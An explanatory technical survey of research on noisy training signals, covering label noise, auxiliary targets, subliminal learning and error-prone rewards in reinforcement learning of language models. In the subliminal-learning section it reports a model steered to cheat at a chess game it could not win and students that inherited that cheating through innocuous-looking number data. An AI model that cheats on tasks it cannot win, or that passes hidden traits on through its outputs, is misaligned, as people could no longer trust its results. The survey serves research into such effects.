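A developer could also train on easy tasks with reliable labels and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which easy examples worked almost as well as hard ones, and others in which hard examples were better. Burns and colleagues found that models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this approach is especially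 doubtful for open-ended research, because human feedback on such research is unreliable. The paper recommends finding better ways to evaluate the hard task itself, so that developers can check whether training on an easier one has worked.

Burns and colleagues suggest a more realistic test, in which people with little knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise a strong model on questions that experts can grade. The experts would still need to know the answers, but the strong model would learn from labels containing human mistakes, which it may imitate much better than a small model's.

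## Can noisy targets make a model better?

Noisy targets can improve a model that would otherwise overfit, because noise can act as a regulariser (anything in training that favours simpler solutions). The benefit is clearest when most labels are right and the errors change from step to step, so that the model can't memorise them. Ordinary regularisers often work just as well. Some targets that look like noise help because they contain information.

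### Replacing labels at random

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, deliberately corrupted correct labels. Each time they trained on an image, they had a probability α of replacing its label with one drawn at random from all K classes. On MNIST, test error fell from 0.86% to 0.66% with the full training set and from 10.92% to 6.38% with only 600 images. Regularisers usually help most when data are scarce, because overfitting is worst then. The method did about as well as dropout. Noise rates of 10% or 20% worked well, but a rate of 50% slowed training and gave worse accuracy than the lower rates.

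Errors in an ordinary dataset stay the same on every pass, so a large network can memorise them. In DisturbLabel, however, each image has its correct label on most passes.

Label smoothing trains on the average of the random labels instead of drawing one. With K classes, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the labelled class and α/K for every other class. For ten classes and α = 0.1, these are 91% and 1%. Ordinary training keeps pushing the predicted probability of the labelled class towards 100%, but the smoothed loss is lowest when the model makes that class 91 times as probable as any other.

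Smoothing and random replacement have the same expected gradient, but Xie and colleagues found that random replacement clearly improved accuracy over ordinary training, while smoothing barely changed it. In their tests, the benefit therefore came from the randomness. Smoothing still became a standard way to improve image classifiers, but *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found a drawback in systems that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. When only 1% of accepted answers on ImageNet were allowed to be wrong, the networks trained with smoothing had to decline almost every image.

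The gradient shows the cause. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing pushes the score of the network's highest-scoring class down by α(1 − 1/K) if that class is correct, and up by α/K if it is wrong. With ten classes and α = 0.1, that is 0.09 down or 0.01 up. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence mainly in correct answers, which makes them harder to tell from mistakes. Xia and colleagues largely undid the damage by rescaling the scores after training.

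Smoothing is attractive for language models mainly because it can improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that open models became less well calibrated when fine-tuned to follow instructions. Smoothing helped prevent this, but much less in some settings, a difference they attribute to the sizes of the model's hidden layers and vocabulary. It is less clear whether smoothing helps when the labels are already noisy. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites one study in which smoothing corrected for label noise and another in which it made predictions too uncertain at high noise levels.

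### Why fresh label noise favours flat solutions

Suppose a network already fits every training label perfectly. The gradient is then zero and ordinary training stops, even if the network does badly on new data. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied what happens if fresh random noise is added to numerical targets at every step. The parameters keep moving, and they settle only at solutions that locally minimise

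(1/n) × Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

among all those that fit the n training examples. Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's prediction for example i with respect to its parameters. The sum is small when small changes to the parameters hardly affect the predictions.

The size of this penalty follows from a short calculation. Take one direction in which the loss has curvature h. Let s be the step size, σ² the variance of the label noise and B the number of examples per step. Each step gives the parameters a random kick with variance s²σ²h/B, while the slope of the loss removes a fraction sh of any displacement. For small steps, the two balance when the displacement has a variance of about sσ²/(2B). The extra loss is h/2 times the squared displacement, so it averages sσ²h/(4B). Adding up all directions gives the quantity that training in effect minimises:

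training loss + (sσ²/4B) × (sum of the curvatures)

A sharp solution, where the curvatures are large, is therefore penalised more than a flat one. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves a general version of this result, in which larger steps penalise the sharpest directions even more, and extends it to classification with random label flips.

To test the theory, Damian and colleagues started from two networks that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training labels but scored only 76% and 48% on the test set. They then continued training, flipping each label with probability 0.2 and redrawing the flips at every step. Both networks moved to flatter solutions and improved, but neither beat a network trained in the usual way from a random start. The 76% network matched that network's test accuracy, and the 48% network came within one percentage point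 of it.

More recent theory identifies cases where training with label noise does better. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that, for a simple classification problem whose inputs contain a weak signal buried in noise, training with label noise works on new data while standard training fails. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves, for linear networks only, that label noise can move a network from barely changing its internal features to learning new ones.

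It is also unclear whether flatness causes the benefit. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found problems on which some of the flattest networks did badly on new data. Methods designed to find flat solutions still worked in some of these cases. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common regularisers often led to sharper solutions, which could still do better on new data. The penalty on curvature is well established, but its value probably depends on the task.

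### Random labels and noisy inputs

A network can learn something useful even from entirely random labels, because the inputs are still real. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images with real ones. In one set-up, the second stage was faster than training from scratch. Training on random labels also enlarges a network's weights, which alone can speed up later learning, but the speed-up remained when the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage.

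In one example, a network trained first on random labels then learned real labels faster, partly because its first-layer weights had aligned with the main directions in which small patches of the images vary. In another, with a different initialisation scale and number of random classes, learning the real labels was slower because the later layers had become too specialised. In both examples, the final accuracy on real labels was lower than without the random-label stage, so training on random labels may save time without producing a better model.

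The same reasoning applies to random auxiliary targets in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent plays a game with rare rewards and must also predict the future values of an arbitrary function of the screen. The function has nothing to do with winning, but predicting it requires some knowledge of how the screen changes. The agent may be able to use that knowledge when a reward arrives.

Noise in the inputs can regularise a model too. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens, during instruction tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older model. Adding noise raised the share of comparisons it won from 29.8% to 64.7%, and by between 7 and 10 percentage points on three other datasets. Scores on tests of knowledge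 and reasoning did not change.

The noise seems to have reduced overfitting, since the model reproduced its training answers less closely and had a slightly lower loss on a different dataset. However, it also wrote longer answers, which automatic judges tend to prefer. Jain and colleagues argue that length cannot explain the whole gain. When they trained only a small add-on to a compressed version of the same model, the gain on Alpaca was less than five points with ChatGPT as the judge, possibly because this kind of training already limits overfitting.

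### How much weight should a noisy auxiliary target get?

An auxiliary objective adds a second loss to the main one:

total loss = L_main + λ × L_aux

Let g be the gradient of the main loss, and let the auxiliary gradient have an average of a and a variance of v. Suppose for simplicity that the main gradient has no noise and the main loss has the same curvature h in every direction. After one step of size s, the main loss is expected to fall by

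s(1 − hs/2)‖g‖² + s(1 − hs)λ(g·a) − ½hs²λ²(‖a‖² + v)

The auxiliary target can help only through the g·a term, which depends on the part of a that points in the same direction as g and grows in proportion to λ. The last term is the harm from moving the parameters in other directions and at random, and it grows with λ².

For example, let g and a both have length 1, with g·a = 0.5, and let v = 8, h = 1 and s = 0.1. The auxiliary target then changes the expected fall in the main loss by 0.045λ − 0.045λ²:

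| λ | Gain from the aligned part | Cost | Total fall in main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.405 | −0.175 |

Giving the auxiliary target a weight of λ = 0.5 speeds up learning by about 12%, λ = 2 almost stops it, and λ = 3 makes the main loss rise. An experiment that tried only λ = 1 would suggest that the auxiliary target is useless.

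More auxiliary data per step allows a larger weight. With ten times as many independent examples, v falls from 8 to 0.8, the best weight rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the gain is five times as large. No amount of data helps if g·a is zero or negative. The formula covers a single step, so it leaves out any regularising effect that builds up over many steps.

### Separating regularisation from information

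An improvement from an auxiliary target does not prove that the target contains useful information, since pure noise might have regularised the model just as well. Three controls help to distinguish these explanations:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets | The same set of targets | The match between targets and inputs |
| Random targets with matched statistics | Properties such as the mean, variance and smoothness over time | Everything else about the real targets |
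| Ordinary regularisers, tuned equally well | The main task | The auxiliary targets |

Suppose an auxiliary target raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. If training with the targets shuffled across inputs also gives 83%, the match between targets and inputs contributed nothing. If it gives 81%, about two of the three points probably come from the information the targets carry about the inputs. If well-tuned weight decay, which penalises large weights, reaches 84% on its own, the auxiliary target may not be worth collecting even if it is informative.

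Matched random targets can help detect side effects of shuffling. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, so shuffling them individually makes the target change more abruptly as well as making it uninformative. Researchers who train models on brain recordings use shuffled recordings as a control, and they need to preserve properties such as this resemblance. A gain that remains after shuffling may come from the inputs, as in the random-label experiments, rather than from regularisation.

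Each control needs its own search for the best λ and learning rate. A model cannot predict shuffled targets for new inputs, so the gradients from them stay noisy and the best λ is likely to be smaller. Reusing the λ chosen for the real targets would put the control at a disadvantage.

### Targets that only look like noise

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait by training on outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then names the owl much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

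A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits without using the extra outputs, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random pixels. The student's training included no digits or labels, but it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

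Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this with a simplified case in which the teacher takes a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the digit loss at the shared starting weights, so that the teacher moves in the direction −g. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small parameter changes on the extra outputs. The teacher's extra outputs then change in proportion to −Jg. A student that begins to match them moves in the direction −JᵀJg, which changes its own digit loss in proportion to

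−‖Jg‖²

This is never positive, so to a first approximation, matching the extra outputs cannot make the student worse at digits and usually makes it better. The argument holds only with shared starting weights, because otherwise g and J describe different networks.

The extra outputs are thus an auxiliary target with a small aligned part. Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment during training. The cosine between the two gradients averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But it was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up over about 300 steps. When they removed the aligned part from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

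In language models, the hidden signal seems similarly simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Students trained on numbers generated by a teacher with this instruction learned a similar vector, but students trained on numbers from a teacher without it did not. Traits transfer poorly between different models because the models represent concepts differently.

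*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. The control can therefore detect information that a person reading the data would miss.

Regularisation makes a student model more likely to acquire its teacher's preferences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights could change freely, and 87% of the time when training was restricted to a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction. Penalising large changes had a similar effect. With 500,000 sequences, even the unrestricted student acquired the preference, but repeating a small set many times was no substitute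 for new data. A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference is a simple pattern shared by all the sequences, and a student that can't easily memorise each sequence learns the pattern instead.

These experiments also show why equal tuning matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared adapters of different ranks at a single learning rate. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and concluded that the effect was an artefact of adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly.

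Subliminal learning can transfer a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, and a variant of the method reached 59.8%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. Earlier results had suggested that subliminal learning was limited to simple traits. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

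Training on numbers also passed on a tendency to cheat. The teacher was a model steered to tamper with a computer chess game that it could not win fairly, and the students were trained only on numbers it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered model, or from models steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

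## How much random error in its rewards can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error in its rewards, as long as the verifier rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones. In theory, such errors slow learning without changing the final result. In practice, training budgets are limited, so noisier rewards usually produce a less accurate model, and some models fail at noise levels that others tolerate.

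### Why Youden's J sets the direction of learning

Suppose that a verifier has a fixed false-positive rate, FP, and a fixed false-negative rate, FN. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is 1 − FP − FN, which is Youden's J. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both rewards, which leaves the difference unchanged, and divides both by the same standard deviation σ. In a large group, the expected advantage of a correct answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by

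J / σ

This is the central result of *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). If the model answers correctly with probability c, the average reward is q = FP + Jc, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

Take two verifiers with the same J of 0.3. A strict one never rewards a wrong answer but refuses 70% of correct ones. A lax one rewards every correct answer but also 70% of wrong ones. The table gives the gap in expected advantage, J/σ:

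| Share of answers correct | Perfect verifier | Strict verifier | Lax verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

The strict verifier's rewards are rare when the model is usually wrong, and the lax verifier's rejections are rare when the model is usually right, so in each case the rare result stands out from the rest of the group.

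Since σ is always positive, the sign of J decides what happens:

- **J above zero:** correct answers have the higher expected advantage, and training makes them more common.
- **J equal to zero:** the reward carries no information about correctness, as if the verifier had tossed a coin, and accuracy changes only by chance.
- **J below zero:** wrong answers have the higher expected advantage, and training makes the model worse.

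### Does noise change where training ends?

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for a single question. With s as the learning rate, the share of correct answers changes at a rate of

s × (J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

One factor of c(1 − c) appears because training needs both correct and wrong answers to compare. The other appears because a given change in the model's internal scores shifts a probability most when that probability is near one half.

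If J is above zero, this rate is positive for every c between 0 and 1, so accuracy keeps rising towards 100%. Training with a verifier whose J is 0.3 leads to the same end point as training with a perfect one, but more slowly. Ignoring changes in σ, halving J doubles the number of steps. If the random pushes must also average out as well as they would with clean rewards, training needs a lower learning rate and about 1/J² times as many steps, the same squared law as for effective sample size.

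False negatives permanently slow learning. Without them, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many steps. With any fixed false-negative rate, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so halving it takes twice as many.

The model must already succeed sometimes. If its success rate c is zero, it never learns, even from a perfect verifier. Very low success rates are nearly as bad. A model that is right 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 8% of groups of eight. If the verifier rejects 70% of correct answers, only about 2% of groups contain a correct answer that is rewarded.

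The result also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, that groups are large and steps small, and that training can continue indefinitely. It assumes as well that nothing but the reward affects the model. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Training then stops where the penalty balances the reward, and noise weakens only the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with clean rewards. In their idealised model,

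log-odds of final accuracy = log-odds of original accuracy + J/(βσ)

where β is the weight of the penalty and σ depends on the final accuracy. With β = 1, a model that starts at 20% ends at 68% with perfect rewards and at 36% if both error rates are 0.3. With β = 0.1, it ends above 99% in both cases. A light penalty is therefore unlikely to explain a large loss of accuracy by itself.

### Python problems with deliberate errors

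To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the software test results and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
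| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed close to J = 0, as predicted. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisier ones were still behind, so it's unclear whether all of them would eventually have reached the same accuracy. Over that many steps, a J of 0.7 reduced the improvement by more than a quarter.

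The collapse at J = −0.1 is far more severe than such a weak signal should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and gives a reward of 0. Some of those answers might have been correct if completed, so cutting them off adds false negatives and lowers J further.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues link this to the late-stage rates, but by those rates the lax verifier, which had no false negatives, should have done better. The model's starting accuracy of 12.8% is a better explanation. At that accuracy, the gap in expected advantage between right and wrong answers is 2.3 times as large with the strict verifier as with the lax one, according to the large-group formula. In groups of eight, the strict verifier often rewards no answer, but a direct calculation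 still puts the ratio at about 1.25. By the same reasoning, false negatives should do more harm than false positives once the model is right most of the time, so the result is not a general reason to prefer strict verifiers.

### Flipped rewards in mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards of all four answers for a random 40% of questions. This gives a J of 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, J was zero and training failed. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, but the sign of J matters in PPO for the same reason.

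Most of that rise is weak evidence of learning from noisy judgements of correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model's reasoning became too long to finish. The model apparently had most of the necessary skill already, and almost any reward that encouraged step-by-step work brought it out. Checking the answers raised the peak by 5.6 points, and the run with rewards flipped for 40% of questions kept about a third of that gain.

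Gupta and Joshi report that entirely random rewards raised a related model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model had probably seen the test, because it could complete the text of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each. A gain at J = 0 therefore doesn't refute the theory, which covers only what the model learns from the reward's information about correctness.

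Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less error. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Even with clean rewards, it did far worse than the Qwen models, which Lv and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning ability. The equation for large groups predicts slow progress here, not collapse. But small groups add random drift, and the accuracy of a model that seldom succeeds could drift so close to zero that the model no longer produces correct answers to learn from. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

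Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained with the 85% reward model had a win rate only four percentage points higher than its loss rate against the model trained with the 75% one, but about 25 points higher against the model trained with the 65% one. The 65% reward model's scores were also closer together, so its error rate may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

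### Why flipping whole groups does less harm

Lv and colleagues reversed all of a question's rewards together because they expected that flipping the rewards of single answers would only slow learning. They did not test this, and later experiments suggest otherwise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two kinds of noise on the MBPP programming exercises.

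When noise reverses a whole group, every reward r becomes 1 − r. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m, and the standard deviation σ stays the same. Each advantage therefore becomes

((1 − r) − (1 − m)) / σ = −(r − m) / σ = −A

If this happens with probability η, the average advantage is

(1 − η)A + η(−A) = (1 − 2η)A

The average update shrinks but points in the right direction as long as η is below one half. The algebra leaves out GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the model, and that limit can make the scaling inexact.

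Flipping the rewards of individual answers also multiplies the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers by 1 − 2η, but it changes the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is correct. With clean rewards, its advantage is 3.87. If noise reverses every reward in 10% of groups, its average advantage falls to 3.10. If noise instead flips each reward independently with probability 10%, its average advantage falls to about 2.28, because the extra rewards usually increase the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides.

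Groups in which every answer is correct make the difference larger. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the group has no effect on the model. If each reward is instead flipped independently with a probability of 10%, about 81% of these groups contain at least one flip. When exactly one reward is flipped, the correct answer it belongs to gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get 0.26 each. The effects of these flips cancel on average but add noise to training, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

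With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 89.1 when Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole groups of answers and 86.4 when they reversed those for single answers, compared with 90.0 for clean rewards. GLM4 9B's corresponding scores were 90.0, 86.6 and 90.5. The score is the average percentage of tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without properly marked code. The team ran the single-answer experiments only once or twice per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

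Real verifiers' errors probably fall between these two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group noise most thoroughly. These are Qwen3 8B's average scores over two fixed points late in training, from three to six runs at each noise level:

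| Groups reversed | Score | Difference from clean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The interval allows for a loss of almost three points at 20%, although the measured loss looks negligible. Noise also never affected the penalty for missing code. The model scored only 48.7 before training, partly because many answers were cut off, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish its answers.

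A separate experiment varied false positives and false negatives independently. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to prioritize avoiding false positives, but Plesner and colleagues explain in the latest version of their paper that this experiment can't support such advice. For each group of results, the software decided at random whether to mark all correct results as wrong, and separately whether to mark all wrong results as correct. If only one of these happened, every reward was the same and the model learned nothing from that group. If both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes.

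### Do noisy rewards improve generalisation?

Some noisy runs did better than clean ones. With 10% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B at its best wrote fully correct programs 84.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% with clean rewards. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best score was 60.4% with 5% noise and 60.0% without. Noise can regularise a model in supervised learning, so a real benefit would not be surprising.

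These comparisons do not establish that noisy rewards have a regularising effect. The programming result comes from two runs per setting and the science result from one. Both use the best score during training, which tends to favour runs with more evaluations. The programming comparison had only 90 exercises, and used the same ones to choose each run's best point and to report its score. Showing a benefit to generalisation would require a test on problems that played no part in choosing the model, which Plesner and colleagues did not have. They also point out that the (1 − 2η) result is enough to explain why learning still works despite the noise, without any regularising effect.

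### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, a simple formula removes the bias from its rewards:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

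This correction has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, keeps the factor of 1/J.

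To estimate the error rates, they took 20% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes on the 1,494 examples. This measures J to within about 0.11, but the false-positive rate for altered solutions may differ from the rate for wrong solutions that the model writes itself.

Correction raised accuracy in all 22 of the paper's main comparisons using Dr. GRPO. The largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%, for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. The gains on programming problems were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

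A higher learning rate might have worked as well as the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every reward's contribution to the update by the same factor, 1/J. Raising the learning rate by that factor and lowering the KL penalty's weight to match gives the same update, at least in plain gradient descent. The main comparisons are with uncorrected training, so they don't separate the benefit of removing bias from the benefit of larger steps. With artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected training, compared with 65.7% when trained on clean rewards. Correction can at best restore the clean update on average, so the settings for the clean run may have been too conservative.

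In ordinary GRPO, correction can do something that a learning rate cannot. Noise multiplies the average update for each question by J times the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation. If both error rates are 0.2, this factor is 0.60 for a question that the model gets right half the time and 0.31 for one that it gets right 95% of the time. Noise thus shifts the emphasis away from questions that the model has almost mastered (or almost always fails), and estimating the clean standard deviation can restore it. El Mansouri and colleagues' results for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K are encouraging but uncertain:

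| Reward model | No correction | Rewards corrected | Rewards and standard deviation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Correcting only the rewards should change nothing in GRPO, so the first two columns of scores should be equal. They differ by 3.7 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, which suggests how much scores vary by chance. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points.

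Correction is also useful when error rates differ between kinds of question. If J is 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.3 for algebra, uncorrected Dr. GRPO weights arithmetic three times as heavily as algebra. Dividing each reward by its own J restores the balance, but it also more than triples the random noise in the updates from algebra. Estimating J separately for each kind of question takes more checked examples, especially where J is small.

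Cai and colleagues (2025) developed two corrections, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. The backward correction needs both error rates, like the formula above, and becomes unstable as J approaches zero. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. One rate can be enough if, for example, each rewarded answer gets a weight of FN and each refused answer gets a weight of −(1 − FN). Correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong answers an average of −J, so training still favours correct answers at any false-positive rate that keeps J positive.

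To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. The forward correction still helped with the format errors, but it failed when wrong answer keys repeated the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

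## Why do repeated errors in rewards do more harm than random ones?

Repeated errors do more harm because they push a model in the same direction every time, while random errors push it in different directions and mostly cancel out. In reinforcement learning the model also writes the answers it learns from, so once a mistake earns a reward, the model can make that mistake more often. The most harmful errors let the model earn a reward on almost any question with the same trick. An error may do little harm if it never penalises correct answers and doesn't reward such a trick.

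### Gains from wrong and random rewards

The random-reward gains mentioned in the previous section come from *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), whose results also began the dispute over wrong answer keys. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
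|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common answer that was apparently wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward went to the model when it repeated its most common answer to a training problem. Training used only the problems where a checker had marked that answer wrong.

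OLMo2-7B, by contrast, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains shrank on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, wrong and random rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, held after the models' training data ended, the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

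Writing code more often can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain from coin-toss rewards. If answers with code stayed as accurate as they were at the start, a model that wrote code in every answer would score 60.9%, which is 11.5 points above its starting score. The model may also write code mainly for easier problems, in which case more code would help even less. But prompts that encouraged code also raised accuracy, so the habit itself seems useful.

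### How could a coin toss teach anything?

Under random rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each round of updates can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.05 can then move only between 0.04 and 0.06. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit would be 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping doesn't limit this token's rise. Clipping therefore favours tokens that are already likely, and random rewards can strengthen whatever the model does most often.

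Other researchers doubt that this is enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found that clipping under false rewards made a model's outputs more predictable, but that predictability alone did not improve its performance. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also found that the clipping bias was too small to carry a learning signal, and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family.

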